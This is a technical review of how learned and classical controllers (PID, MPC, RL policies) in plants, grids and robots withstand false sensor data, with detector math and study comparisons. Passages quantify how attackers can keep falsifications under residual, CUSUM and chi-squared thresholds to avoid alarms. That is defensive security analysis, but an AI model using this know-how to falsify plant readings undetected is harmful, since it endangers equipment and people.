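The strongest attack used reinforcement learning to discover which inputs to change and when, and it mostly changed those for the body's orientation and the front legs. A single gradient step maximises the immediate change in the command, which differs from the eventual harm because the robot may recover from one bad step. It may also fail to recover, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations compound as one disturbed state leads to the next. The Jacobian argument covers only one step, so it doesn't account for recovery or compounding.

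In a second study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the same group tested ANYmal on three kinds of terrain with an attack budget of 0.125. On flat ground, the average reward was 0.975 without an attack, 0.967 with random noise and 0.623 under the strongest attack. The robot fell in four of the ten attacked runs, and the rewards varied so widely between runs that few were close to the average.

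One gradient step reduced this policy's reward on flat ground by only 4%, compared with 21% for the ANYmal policy in the first study, even though the budget was larger. The two policies had the same number of layers and units and were trained with the same algorithm. As in CityLearn, the result for one trained policy poorly predicts the result for another.

In the first study, the guided attacks reduced reward by between 9 and 33 times as much as random noise of the same size. A linear policy would also show such a gap. With 34 equally weighted inputs, a guided perturbation moves a linear command about six times as far as shifts in random directions do. If the lost reward grows with the square of the error in the command, as it roughly does near an optimum, the guided perturbation reduces reward by 34 times as much. Neither study tested a linear policy, so the gap alone doesn't establish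 that using neural networks increased the vulnerability.

Random noise is a poor test for any controller with many inputs. In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested a network that balanced a pole on a cart, and their guided search exposed a vulnerability that exhaustive random simulation had missed. A single PID loop is easier to test because it has only one measurement to vary.

Later research considers attackers with less access and policies with more complex internals. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only recordings of the task being done safely, not necessarily by the policy under attack. The attacker must still read and alter the policy's inputs at every step. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark meant to show which part of the model fails in policies that use a learned model of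 their surroundings. Training against attacks can reduce the damage, but *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study of Atari games in which policies trained this way were still sensitive to input changes in some directions.

These examples are all robots rather than industrial processes. A running robot can fall within a second, while many tanks and reactors take minutes or hours to leave their safe range. Whether small perturbations matter at all in a plant depends on what else the attacker can do.

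### Simple formulas that failed more often than deep networks

In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) found that shorter, more readable controllers were less safe on two standard test problems, keeping a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a moving cart.

The researchers trained a deep network for each problem and then fitted simpler controllers to its behaviour. One was a small network with 10 or 25 units, and others were short algebraic formulas, which they tuned further. They also included a published formula for the pendulum. To test robustness, they changed the simulator's time step or its method of calculating motion, and searched for starting states from which the controller never reached its goal.

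For the pendulum, the average scores looked similar under the original simulator, but not after a change in the calculation method alone (closer to zero is better):

| Pendulum controller | Original simulator | Changed method |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 |
| Fitted formula, first version | −207 | −604 |
| Fitted formula, second version | −165 | −659 |
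| Published formula | −150 | −703 |

The formulas did badly because from some starting states the pendulum repeated the same motion forever and never settled upright. Cyranka and colleagues proved by computer that such motions exist. They also searched for a stable repeating motion with the deep network on the pendulum and found none, although some starting states gave unusually poor results.

On the cart, the deep network again had the best average. But with the time step halved, its worst observed run scored about −396,000, compared with −11,000 for the formula. The deep network failed less often, so here too the ranking depends on the measure.

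Cyranka and colleagues varied the simulator and the starting state but not the measurements, so their results don't directly measure vulnerability to false data. Their formulas also aren't PID loops. The published formula divides by the cosine of the pendulum's angle, so its raw command grows without limit as the pendulum approaches horizontal.

A PID loop is predictable because it is linear, not because it is short. A stable linear PI loop on a linear plant settles from every starting level as long as its valve stays within range, and an engineer can prove this from a few numbers. Neither the deep networks nor the formulas that replaced them have that guarantee.

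## Does neural fragility matter if an attacker can write any value?

A neural policy's extra sensitivity to small errors matters only if something stops the attacker from using large false readings. Otherwise, one large false reading drives the valve to its limit, whether the controller is a PI loop or a neural policy, and the attacker has little use for small errors spread carefully over thirty sensors.

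### A remote control for the valve

Suppose a PI loop with a gain of 100 percentage points per metre holds the tank at two metres with the valve half open. An attacker makes the measurement read 0.5 metres too low. The proportional term adds 100 · 0.5 = 50 points, and the valve opens from 50% to 100% at once. A reading 0.5 metres too high shuts it. Every position in between also has a reading that produces it. If I is the integral term in points, the valve moves to u when the measurement is

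y = r − (u − I)/K.

With I at 50, a reading of 1.7 metres sets the valve to 80%, so an attacker who can write any reading can choose the valve's opening. The tank policy described earlier, whose valve jumped by 16 points for a one-centimetre error, gives this attacker no additional control.

The PI loop may even be the easier target, because anyone can guess that a low reading from the level sensor opens the inlet. If a learned policy reads thirty sensors, an outsider may not know which combination of readings opens the valve. This gives the policy some protection, but only until the attacker learns how it normally behaves.

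Controllers still differ in how far and how fast they can move the valve. In the two-square-metre tank, with 10 litres a second flowing out, a fully open valve raises the water from two metres to the rim in 200 seconds. A policy whose output cannot exceed 70% takes 500 seconds. The MPC that could move its valve by only two percentage points a minute took about 12 minutes. These limits work on any kind of controller, but they have drawbacks. For example, a valve capped at 70% cannot supply a demand above 14 litres a second.

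If an attacker has unlimited write access, the worst case depends on the actuator and its limits, and the formula or network that computes the command hardly matters.

### Checks that rule out large falsifications

Many attackers cannot write any value they like, or cannot do so for long before something rejects the value or raises an alarm.

The simplest safeguard is a range check, which rejects readings that the sensor could not produce. It does little for the tank, where 1.5 metres is an ordinary level. A rate check, which rejects changes that are too fast to be real, would delay the attack but not prevent it. With the flows above, the level cannot change by more than five millimetres a second, so an attacker would need at least 100 seconds to lower the reading by half a metre without failing the check.

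Redundant sensors can give more protection. If three sensors measure the level and the controller uses the middle value, an attacker who falsifies one of them can never push the result outside the range of the other two readings. An attacker who falsifies two sensors removes this protection. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) points out that engineers have studied such methods for more than four decades, but designed them for equipment failures and accidents. Three sensors rarely fail in the same way at the same time, but one intruder may be able to falsify all three if they share a network.

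Partial access also limits an attacker when different parts of a plant affect each other. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water treatment system to detect attacks downstream of where they began. Someone who can only disturb a sensor physically, like the experimenters with the cigarette smoke and the candle, can rarely produce an exact value.

### What a residual detector allows

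A residual detector compares each measurement with a prediction. For the tank, a simple prediction ŷ starts from the previous reading and adds the change in level that the measured inflow and outflow should have caused. The residual is

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k),

and the detector raises an alarm if |r(k)| exceeds a threshold τ. It judges each reading separately and forgets the earlier ones.

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, remembers them. It keeps a running total S and updates it at every check:

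S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − δ).

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the typical residual, so noise alone rarely accumulates. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold c, then resets S to zero.

Both detectors limit the harm an attacker can do without an alarm. With the simple detector, no single residual can exceed τ, so N residuals add up to at most N·τ. With the CUSUM, each check raises the total by at least |r| − δ. If there has been no alarm, the total is at most c, so the residuals add up to at most

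c + N·δ.

Suppose the attacker falsifies only the tank's level readings, and the flow meters stay accurate. Each prediction starts from the previous level reading, so the error in the latest reading is the sum of all the residuals since the last accurate reading. Suppose also that the detectors check once a minute, τ is 1 centimetre, δ is 2 millimetres and c is 2 centimetres.

| Largest error without an alarm | Simple detector | CUSUM |
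|---|---|---|
| After one check | 1 cm | 2.2 cm |
| After an hour | 60 cm | 14 cm |
| Shortest time to an error of one metre | 100 minutes | about 8 hours |

The half-metre jump that opened the valve fully now triggers an alarm. To avoid the alarm, an attacker who could write any value must now keep each change to a centimetre or two, so the controller's sensitivity to small changes starts to matter.

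A one-centimetre error moves the PI loop's valve by one point and eventually shifts the water by one centimetre. With the two-sensor policy that learned weights of 1,000 and −900, if the first sensor reads a centimetre too low and the second a centimetre too high, the valve opens by 19 points and the water settles 19 centimetres above the set point. With the same limit of one centimetre of error per sensor, the policy with weights of 50 and 50 would never be off by more than one centimetre. All three controllers perform equally well when the measurements are true.

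The difference between controller types shrinks again over several hours. Even with the CUSUM detector, the error an attacker can introduce without raising an alarm grows by 12 centimetres an hour, and any accurate controller will shift the real water level by the same amount. With a detector in place, the controller type therefore matters most for fast attacks, and an independent high-level switch may be the only protection against slow ones.

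### Checking all the sensors together

With many sensors, a detector can combine the residuals into one number. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use

z = rᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · r,

where r is now the list of residuals and Σ describes how much they normally vary and move together. If the residuals are independent, z is the sum of their squares, each measured in units of its normal spread. A chi-squared detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. The CUSUM version accumulates z and subtracts an allowance b at each step. Without an attack, z averages the number of sensors, so b has to be larger than that or the total climbs by itself.

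A joint check works well against many small errors that add up. For the linear controller with 30 inputs, each weighted by 0.1, suppose each residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.005. Thirty separate checks with a combined false-alarm rate of 2% would let an attacker move the valve by about 5 points in one step. One joint chi-squared check with the same false-alarm rate would allow about 2 points.

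Murguia and Ruths also calculated how much harm an attacker could do over the long run without triggering an alarm. They assumed a worst-case attacker who controls every sensor and knows the plant model, the estimator and the detector. The bound on the extra error in the estimated state is proportional to √α for the chi-squared detector and √b for the CUSUM, so the ratio of the two bounds is √(α/b).

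In the paper's simulated reactor with a heat exchanger and three sensors, both detectors gave false alarms in about 2% of checks. With α at 9.83 and b at 6, the chi-squared bound was 1.28 times the other detector's. This α lets a single residual reach about three times its normal standard deviation, which is a narrow limit for an attacker who could otherwise write any value. The paper also states that with two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large, but its formula gives 1.5 to 2.1 times.

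The bound applies only to plants that settle by themselves, so it doesn't cover the tank, where the permitted error keeps growing. It also limits only the error in the estimate. How far the plant moves still depends on how strongly the controller reacts to that error.

### How much detection helped in a water treatment plant

Urbina and colleagues argue that counting how many attacks a detector catches, a common way to evaluate it, is useless against an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it, because the detection rate is then zero by definition. They instead measure how far such an attacker can push the plant per unit of time, and plot that against the average time between false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces the harm but causes more false alarms.

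The first attack on the water treatment testbed targeted the pH sensor. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes and pipes. A simple linear model had caught every ordinary attack in the tests, but an adaptive attacker facing a larger linear model brought the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. Against the most detailed nonlinear model tested, the same attack took more than five minutes. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. Better prediction delayed the drop by a few minutes, which is useful only if a person or an automated system responds in that time.

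They then attacked a water tank whose inlet opened at 0.5 metres and closed at 0.8. The tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needed an error of 0.3 metres. In 20 attacks averaging 40 minutes, a simple residual check allowed large spills unless its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented all spills with a false alarm about every 170 minutes, or roughly three in an eight-hour shift, which may be enough for operators to stop believing the alarms.

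Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at a working U.S. water facility with more than 100 controllers. Models of two closely related signals restricted an attacker more than models of one signal, if the attacker could falsify only one of the two. A policy that reads many sensors may be exposed to more false values, but those sensors also give a detector more ways to find contradictions.

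Their last experiment comes closest to comparing controllers. In a simulated power grid, they attacked the frequency measurement under proportional control and under PI control, and the long-term effect was the same. The controller did matter when the attacker took over the actuator instead, because PI control brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. The simulation included neither MPC nor a learned controller, but it supports the view that, once a detector limits the falsification, the choice between two simple control laws makes little difference in the long run.

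These limits fail if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. Urbina and colleagues note that such an attacker can report the measurements the model predicts while driving the plant anywhere. An alarm also has to lead to a safe response, because the defence may itself cause an accident if the plant ignores good measurements after a false alarm. Urbina and colleagues describe the choice of response as one of the biggest open problems.

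Some detectors make a small deliberate change and look for its effect. Dai, He and colleagues, in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, add private random noise to the set point. True measurements follow these small movements, but an attacker who cannot see the set point doesn't know what to imitate. According to the paper's theorem for a linear plant under PID control, a sensor that passes two statistical tests has an average distortion of zero. The tests average over an unlimited time, so the theorem doesn't exclude a short burst of false readings, which may be enough to fill a tank. The method also improved detection in a simulated nonlinear chemical plant, with little effect on production. Since it only needs measurements that follow a set point, it could also protect a learned controller that tracks one.

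A fair comparison therefore has to give every controller the same checks. If only one has a good detector, that controller will look safer, whether it is a PI loop or a neural policy.

### The dispute over small perturbations

Security researchers have long doubted whether real attackers would keep to the small changes that most research on gradient-guided perturbations assumes.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. A popular scenario at the time was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. They reply that knocking the sign over would be far easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The equivalent in a plant is a level reading stuck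 at zero, which the plant has to cope with anyway because sensors break. Gilmer and colleagues also note that attackers can fool hand-written rules and people, so the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

A defence designed only for small changes can fail against large ones. One leading defence, for a network that reads handwritten digits, had not yet been broken under the small-change rule it was built for. Large changes to the background pixels defeated it on every image while leaving the digits readable. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image fooled the network after a median of six attempts. Similarly, a policy trained to tolerate errors of a centimetre may still fail when a sensor freezes.

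The paper argues that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs should be assumed to make the system less secure. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagreed. He thought the number of mistakes matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Gradient-guided errors are rare among all possible inputs but easy to find.

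In a plant that uses a residual detector, "small changes only" is a real constraint on the attacker, because the detector sets a numerical limit. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that no simple numerical distance matches what a person notices in a picture doesn't apply there. However, the experiments on batteries and robots limited each false reading to a fixed distance from the true one, whereas a detector limits the reading's distance from a prediction, which may itself rest on earlier false readings. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker can do. They may also overestimate what an attacker can do with access to only a few sensors.

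Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no case involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They also examined phishing websites that a security company's neural detector was uncertain about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the others used tricks that have been known for decades. In a contest to get past a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

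Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They found that only three of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences gave a cost in dollars. But they answer their own question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". An incident database is also likely to miss attacks that nobody noticed. Stuxnet had no neural network to attack, so it doesn't settle the question either.

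The phishing result should worry owners of learned controllers even if its conclusion about gradients is correct. Most of those websites confused the network because they were unlike its training data, and the attackers didn't have to calculate anything. A crude false reading can also give a learned controller an input unlike those it was trained on.

Recent papers disagree about how much attackers' lack of access to gradients protects a system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) sides with Apruzzese and colleagues, arguing that outsiders cannot obtain a deployed network intrusion detector's gradients and that the features it reads constrain each other too tightly for arbitrary changes. Plant measurements similarly constrain each other, but only a detector that checks those relationships can use them.

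*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also describes full access to a model as unrealistic for most targets. It presents attacks built on a substitute model as the realistic threat, because the attacker interacts with the real system only once, at the end. The imitation attack on the CityLearn battery policies was of this kind.

Trial and error is another substitute for gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, but doesn't test this assumption. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested similar attacks on commercial image-recognition services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services. Trial and error should be harder still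 in a plant, where each attempt moves real equipment and may trigger an alarm.

The argument about attacker effort also assumes that expertise is scarce, and AI systems are changing that. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published defences without help, and at the time it called the task "hard—but not intractable" for them. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) already includes a one-step gradient test in an auditing task for AI agents. But easier access to expertise doesn't give anyone access to a plant's sensors, and a gradient is still unnecessary where a single false reading is enough.

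None of these papers studied an industrial controller. In a plant, an attacker has no reason to exploit a network's sensitivity to small input changes unless the plant's checks are tight enough to stop crude falsification. If they are, exploiting that sensitivity may be the quickest remaining attack, but only for someone who can falsify the right sensors and has the policy, a good copy of it, or enough chances to experiment.

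### Attackers for whom the controller type matters

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what they can read and what they can alter. The same distinctions show where the choice of controller makes a difference:

| Attacker | Does the controller type make a difference? |
|---|---|
| Writes any value to every input, with no checks | Hardly. The actuator's range and speed limits decide the harm. |
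| Shifts one controlled measurement by a constant amount | Not in the long run, if the controllers are equally accurate. Tuning decides how quickly the plant moves. |
| Freezes one measurement away from the set point | Yes, and it can favour a neural policy. An integral term or a disturbance estimate keeps growing, while a policy without memory does not wind up. |
| Falsifies one of three redundant sensors | Not if every controller receives the middle value. It can if a policy reads all three directly. |
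| Disturbs a sensor physically, with little precision | Sometimes. An unfamiliar combination of readings may provoke an unpredictable response from a policy. |
| Makes small, coordinated changes to many sensors and has a copy of the controller | Yes, more than in any other case. Steep or badly balanced responses to many inputs can multiply the harm. |
| Makes the same changes but has only records of the controller's behaviour | Yes, but the attack is usually weaker because the attacker has to rely on an imitation. |
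| Increases an error slowly over hours, within a detector's limits | Little on a tank, because every accurate controller follows the false measurement. |
| Controls every sensor and every actuator | No. The controller no longer affects the plant. |

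## What have direct comparisons of learned and classical controllers found?

In most of the few published comparisons, learned controllers did better than conventional ones when measurements were false, even though small errors can mislead some neural policies. Learned controllers held voltage in a simulated microgrid and frequency in a simulated two-area power grid closer to target than conventional ones did. In a third simulation, PID and MPC with learned tuning had smaller errors than the benchmark controllers.

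These results are weaker evidence than they look. Only the microgrid study searched for a damaging attack on each controller, and its search worked badly on the learned ones. The other two studies used a few scripted attacks that didn't adapt to the controller. Most other comparisons tested disturbances, noise or changes in the plant instead of false data. Ge and colleagues adapted their attack to the controller in a simulated building, but compared only PI and MPC.

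### A microgrid with an attacker trained against each controller

In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023) simulated a microgrid, a small power network that can run without the main grid, with four generators, two loads, a nominal voltage of 380 volts and a frequency of 60 hertz. When the load changes, a fast controller in each generator lets the voltage and frequency shift slightly, and a slower secondary controller brings them back. They compared several secondary controllers for voltage and used the same frequency controller throughout.

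The conventional voltage controller follows the rule

dV/dt = −c · [ g · (v − v_ref) + Σ (w − w_j) ].

Here v is the generator's measured voltage, v_ref is the target, and V is the voltage its inner control loops are set to produce. The sum compares w, the generator's voltage adjusted for its reactive power, with the same quantity w_j at each neighbouring generator. The gains c and g set the speed of the response.

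Shereen and colleagues call this rule MPC, but the formula contains no prediction, optimisation or limits. It changes V at a rate proportional to the error, as the integral term of a PI controller does, so "integral law" is a better name. They also tested a version designed to discard suspicious values from neighbours. The microgrid has too few communication links for that method, so this version used only local measurements.

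In the learned alternative, each generator has its own policy, which reads the generator's voltage and frequency now and five milliseconds earlier and outputs V directly. Shereen and colleagues trained one set of policies with PPO and another with A2C, a related algorithm, for 25,000 episodes of 1.2 seconds each. They tried two other algorithms, but neither gave satisfactory results.

The attacker could shift every voltage measurement by up to 38 volts and every frequency measurement by up to 0.6 hertz. A separate reinforcement learning agent chose the false values at each step and earned a higher reward the further the voltages moved from their target. The researchers trained this agent against each controller for 20,000 episodes, repeated the training five times and kept the best result. They then tried each attack on all the controllers. The table gives the largest voltage deviation, averaged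 over the generators and 50 episodes, as a fraction of the nominal voltage:

| Attack trained against | Integral law | Integral law, local only | PPO policies | A2C policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral law | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.089 |
| Integral law, local only | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| PPO policies | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| A2C policies | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.068 |

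When the attacker trained against the same controller it later attacked, the deviation was 63 volts under the integral law and 18 volts under the PPO policies. Both sets of learned policies did better than both versions of the integral law in every row of the table.

The harm grew roughly in proportion to the permitted voltage error. Each extra volt of false data added more than a volt of deviation under the integral laws, but less than a volt under the learned policies. Falsifying the measurements of two generators did almost as much harm as falsifying those of all four.

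Random false values hurt the integral law more than the trained attacks hurt the learned policies. However, the random values all lay between zero and the positive limit, so they shifted the voltage measurements by 19 volts on average and acted partly as a constant bias, which integral control passes on in full.

### Other explanations for the microgrid result

The ordinary integral law uses neighbours' measurements and the learned policies don't, so a false value at one generator can spread to others only under that law. The local version, which drops the neighbours' measurements, helps separate this effect from the effect of learning. It cut the deviation from 0.166 to 0.133, which is 28% of the gap between the ordinary integral law and the PPO policies, or 34% of the gap for A2C. With the strongest attack on each controller, the shares rise to 35% and 45%. The neighbours' measurements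 therefore seem to account for a substantial part of the learned policies' advantage, but less than half.

Much of the remaining gap may come from integral action, which would turn a constant bias of 0.1 into a voltage shift of 0.1. With the PPO policies, the voltage shifted by only 0.048 under the attack trained against them. These policies have almost no memory, so they resemble the static law on the heated vessel, where bias caused a smaller shift but the standing error was larger. If the attack had been a constant bias and the policies had behaved like that law, they would have left about half of any steady disturbance uncorrected.

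This is only a rough estimate, because the attacks could change at every step. But in the extreme case, a controller that ignored its measurements and always set V to 380 volts would be immune to false data but useless for secondary control. Shereen and colleagues plot the deviation when there is no attack, but don't discuss whether the learned policies tracked as well as the integral law. Testing both with a lasting change in load would help answer that.

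The attack search also worked poorly on the learned policies. Of the four attacks, the one trained against the PPO policies did them the least harm, causing a deviation of 0.048. The attack trained against the integral law caused a deviation of 0.066 in the same policies, 38% more. The search had therefore missed a stronger attack despite 20,000 training episodes. Shereen and colleagues suggest that attacks are harder to train against the learned policies because their outputs are more random.

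This also undermines their claim that the learned policies require more effort to attack. Attacks on the policies took longer to train, but an attacker could train an attack on the easier integral law and then use it against the policies. PPO still did better under the strongest of the four attacks on each controller, allowing a deviation of 25 volts compared with 51 volts for the local integral law. That ranking holds for the attacks tested, but a neural policy could be vulnerable to a stronger one.

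The experiment also did not test the learned policies against the attack that should harm them most, which uses a policy's gradients to choose small errors that add up across many inputs. Each policy had only four inputs, and the attacker never used the gradients. Other algorithms, a larger network or a policy that reads every generator might have given a different result. Each episode lasted just over a second, which is too short to test a slow drift in the falsified measurements.

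### Scripted attacks on grid frequency

*DRL2FC* (Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou, 2024) compared a learned controller with a tuned PID controller, a model predictive controller and a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for a linear plant. The comparison used a simulated grid with two areas joined by a power line. Each controller adjusted the generators' output to keep the frequency and the power flow between the areas at their normal values.

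The learned controller was a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each available command and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its inputs were the deviations in frequency and in power flow between the areas. It was trained with cyberattacks as well as changes in load.

The researchers simulated three events:

- A small increase in load in one area, followed by a constant false shift in the other area's frequency measurement. Both were 0.01 in per-unit terms, that is, as a fraction of a reference value.
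- Coordinated false pulses in the power-flow measurements of both areas.
- A load change of 0.02 combined with a growing error in one area's control signal. This event altered a command and not a measurement.

In a comparison by Dimitropoulos and colleagues, the learned controller performed about as well as the conventional controllers when the load changed. Only the learned controller brought the frequency back to normal under false data. The paper includes a chart of the frequency for the first event but no numbers for the size of the learned controller's advantage.

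The bias formula predicts the failure of the conventional controllers. The learned controller can avoid the shift only if it has other evidence, which the power flow between the areas may provide. A real frequency change in one area normally changes that flow, but a false reading doesn't until a controller reacts to it. Training under attack could teach a policy to discount a frequency reading that the power flow contradicts.

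This could be a real advantage of learning, because nobody has to write the rule by hand. However, a PID controller or an MPC could have used the same evidence through a residual detector. The experiment compares a controller trained under attack with conventional ones that had no comparable defence. The policy may also recognise only the attacks it was trained on. An attacker who falsified the frequency and the power flow consistently would remove the contradiction between them.

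Learning alone doesn't make a frequency controller resilient. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) analysed how small false-data perturbations affect a different learned frequency controller, then proposed retraining it to make it more resilient.

### A voltage controller with many more inputs

Learned voltage control looks much less secure in Chung and Zhang (2026), *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*. Their policy controls a distribution network, the part of the grid that delivers power to customers. Once an hour it reads the voltages throughout the network, the batteries' charge and the previous settings of other equipment, then sets the inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries.

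The attacker had a copy of the policy and could shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit, the same fraction of the nominal voltage as in the microgrid study. The table compares an attack that took one gradient step with one that took up to 20 smaller steps:

| | No attack | One gradient step | Up to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Average violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
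| Reward (closer to zero is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |

The stronger search caused over eight times as many violations as normal operation and 81% more than the single-step attack, but it reduced the reward less than the single-step attack did. The two measures rank the attacks differently because the reward includes power losses and the cost of moving equipment as well as voltage.

These figures don't include a conventional controller for comparison, and an error of a tenth of the nominal voltage would probably mislead one too. They also count violations, whereas Shereen and colleagues measured the size of the deviation, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the figures fit the earlier argument about inputs. The microgrid policies had four inputs each and were attacked without gradients, while this policy took inputs from a whole network and was attacked using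 gradients. Running the gradient-guided attack on the microgrid policies would be a useful next test.

### Learned tuning of PID and MPC

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, June 2026) included both PID and MPC in its comparison. Its learned layer adjusts a PID or MPC controller instead of operating the actuator directly. One design adjusts the three PID gains at every step, and the other adjusts two weights in an MPC's objective, one for tracking error and one for actuator movement. Fixed bounds limit all these settings.

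The plant has one state x and one input u:

x(k+1) = (1 − Ts/τ) · x(k) + (Ts · K/τ) · u(k).

Ts is the time between samples, K is the plant's gain, and τ is its time constant, which varies. When the input u is constant, x settles at K·u. This is about the simplest self-regulating process possible, like a well-mixed heated vessel.

The controller receives its measurement through a channel with random noise, lost values, delays of up to two samples and a slow drift. The attacks add a growing bias, add stronger noise or freeze the measurement at its last value. No attacker searches for the most damaging timing or size. The benchmarks include PID, MPC and adaptive control, which updates its parameters by a fixed rule.

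Garcés and colleagues trained the learned layers with PPO and with DDPG, an algorithm whose policies give the same output every time they receive the same inputs. They also compared four rewards. The most resilient controllers came from a reward for reducing

e² + λ · I²,

where e is the present error, I the accumulated error and λ a weight. A reward based only on reducing the present error from one step to the next gave faster training but less resilience. PPO produced more consistent results than DDPG.

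MPC with learned tuning had the smoothest responses and the smallest deviations during disturbances. PID with learned tuning was also accurate but reacted more sharply around the attacks. Both had lower average errors than the benchmarks. Adaptive control deviated more, especially under drift and frozen readings. The results are mostly in charts, so it is hard to tell how large the advantages were.

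Part of the learned controllers' advantage may come from selection. Garcés and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of two algorithms, four rewards and two control structures, and chose two for the final comparison after seeing the results. One had shown the best resilience, and the other had shown low error but less resilience. Such a comparison favours the learned controllers unless the benchmarks are tuned with similar care.

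One of their resilience measures also behaves oddly. They call it adaptive capacity and define it as

AdC = 1 − (mean squared error after recovery) / (mean squared error before the attack),

with negative values set to zero. Suppose an accurate controller has a mean squared error of 1 before an attack and returns to exactly 1 afterwards. It has recovered completely, but its score is zero. A poor controller whose error falls from 10 to 5 scores 0.5, although it is still five times worse. Garcés and colleagues describe scores between zero and one as partial recovery, with more error than before the attack. By their formula, such scores mean that the error has fallen below its earlier level.

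The paper also uses the same symbol, y, for the plant's true output and for the measurement that the controller receives, so its formulas don't show which value the error scores use. Under a drift attack, an error calculated from the false measurement would miss most of the harm.

Even if learned tuning clearly did better here, that would be weak evidence about a policy that moves the valve itself. There is also only one measurement, so an attacker can't spread small errors over many sensors.

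### Nine plants and a search for failures

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022), Song, Lyu and colleagues covered more kinds of plant than any other group in this section. They trained neural policies to replace the built-in conventional controllers of nine simulated systems. The original controllers were MPC for a chemical reactor, three driving systems and a rocket landing; PID for a steam condenser and a water tank; and PID or PI with additional rules for a wind turbine and an engine's fuel supply.

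The researchers used only true measurements and varied the external inputs, such as the flow of steam into the condenser, to check whether each plant stayed within its limits. In 100 random tests per controller, the learned controllers performed clearly better than the PID controllers on the condenser and the tank. The PID controllers oscillated and briefly overshot the limits, which the learned controllers never did.

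On the reactor, both kinds of controller stayed within the hard limit. The MPC had a smaller average error, and one of the learned controllers had a smaller maximum error. On the wind turbine, the learned controllers repeatedly broke the safety limit. They also did worse than MPC at parking a car. Song and colleagues suggest that learned controllers struggle with several outputs or requirements at once, because emphasising some requirements in the reward can mean neglecting others.

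They then searched deliberately for inputs that would break a limit. Researchers call this search falsification, but it doesn't involve falsified measurements. A program tries an input, checks how close the plant came to its limit and uses the result to choose a more promising input. Song and colleagues ran four search methods 30 times each, with up to 300 simulations per run. For seven of the plants, the table shows how many of the 30 runs found a failure with the most successful method:

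| Plant | Conventional controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | MPC: 30 | 0 for all three |
| Steam condenser | PID: 30 | 0 for all three |
| Water tank | PID: 30 | 0 for both |
| Engine fuel supply | PI with feedforward: 11 | 0, 30 and 30 |
| Cruise control | MPC: 16 | 1, 9 and 25 |
| Lane keeping | MPC: 30 | 0, 30, 30 and 30 |
| Parking | MPC: 0 | 30 for both |

The reactor's MPC passed all 100 random tests, but three of the four search methods made it violate its limit in every run, typically after 35 to 60 simulations. None of the four made a learned reactor controller do so. The condenser's PID controller failed in the first simulation of every run, which suggests poor tuning more than a hidden weakness.

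Song and colleagues conclude that existing search methods are not effective enough for learned controllers, and the wind turbine results support this. One guided method made the conventional turbine controller fail in all 30 runs but found no failures in either of the two learned controllers it was run on, even though learned turbine controllers had broken the limit in random tests. If a search misses failures that random inputs can find, passing it is weak evidence that a controller is safe.

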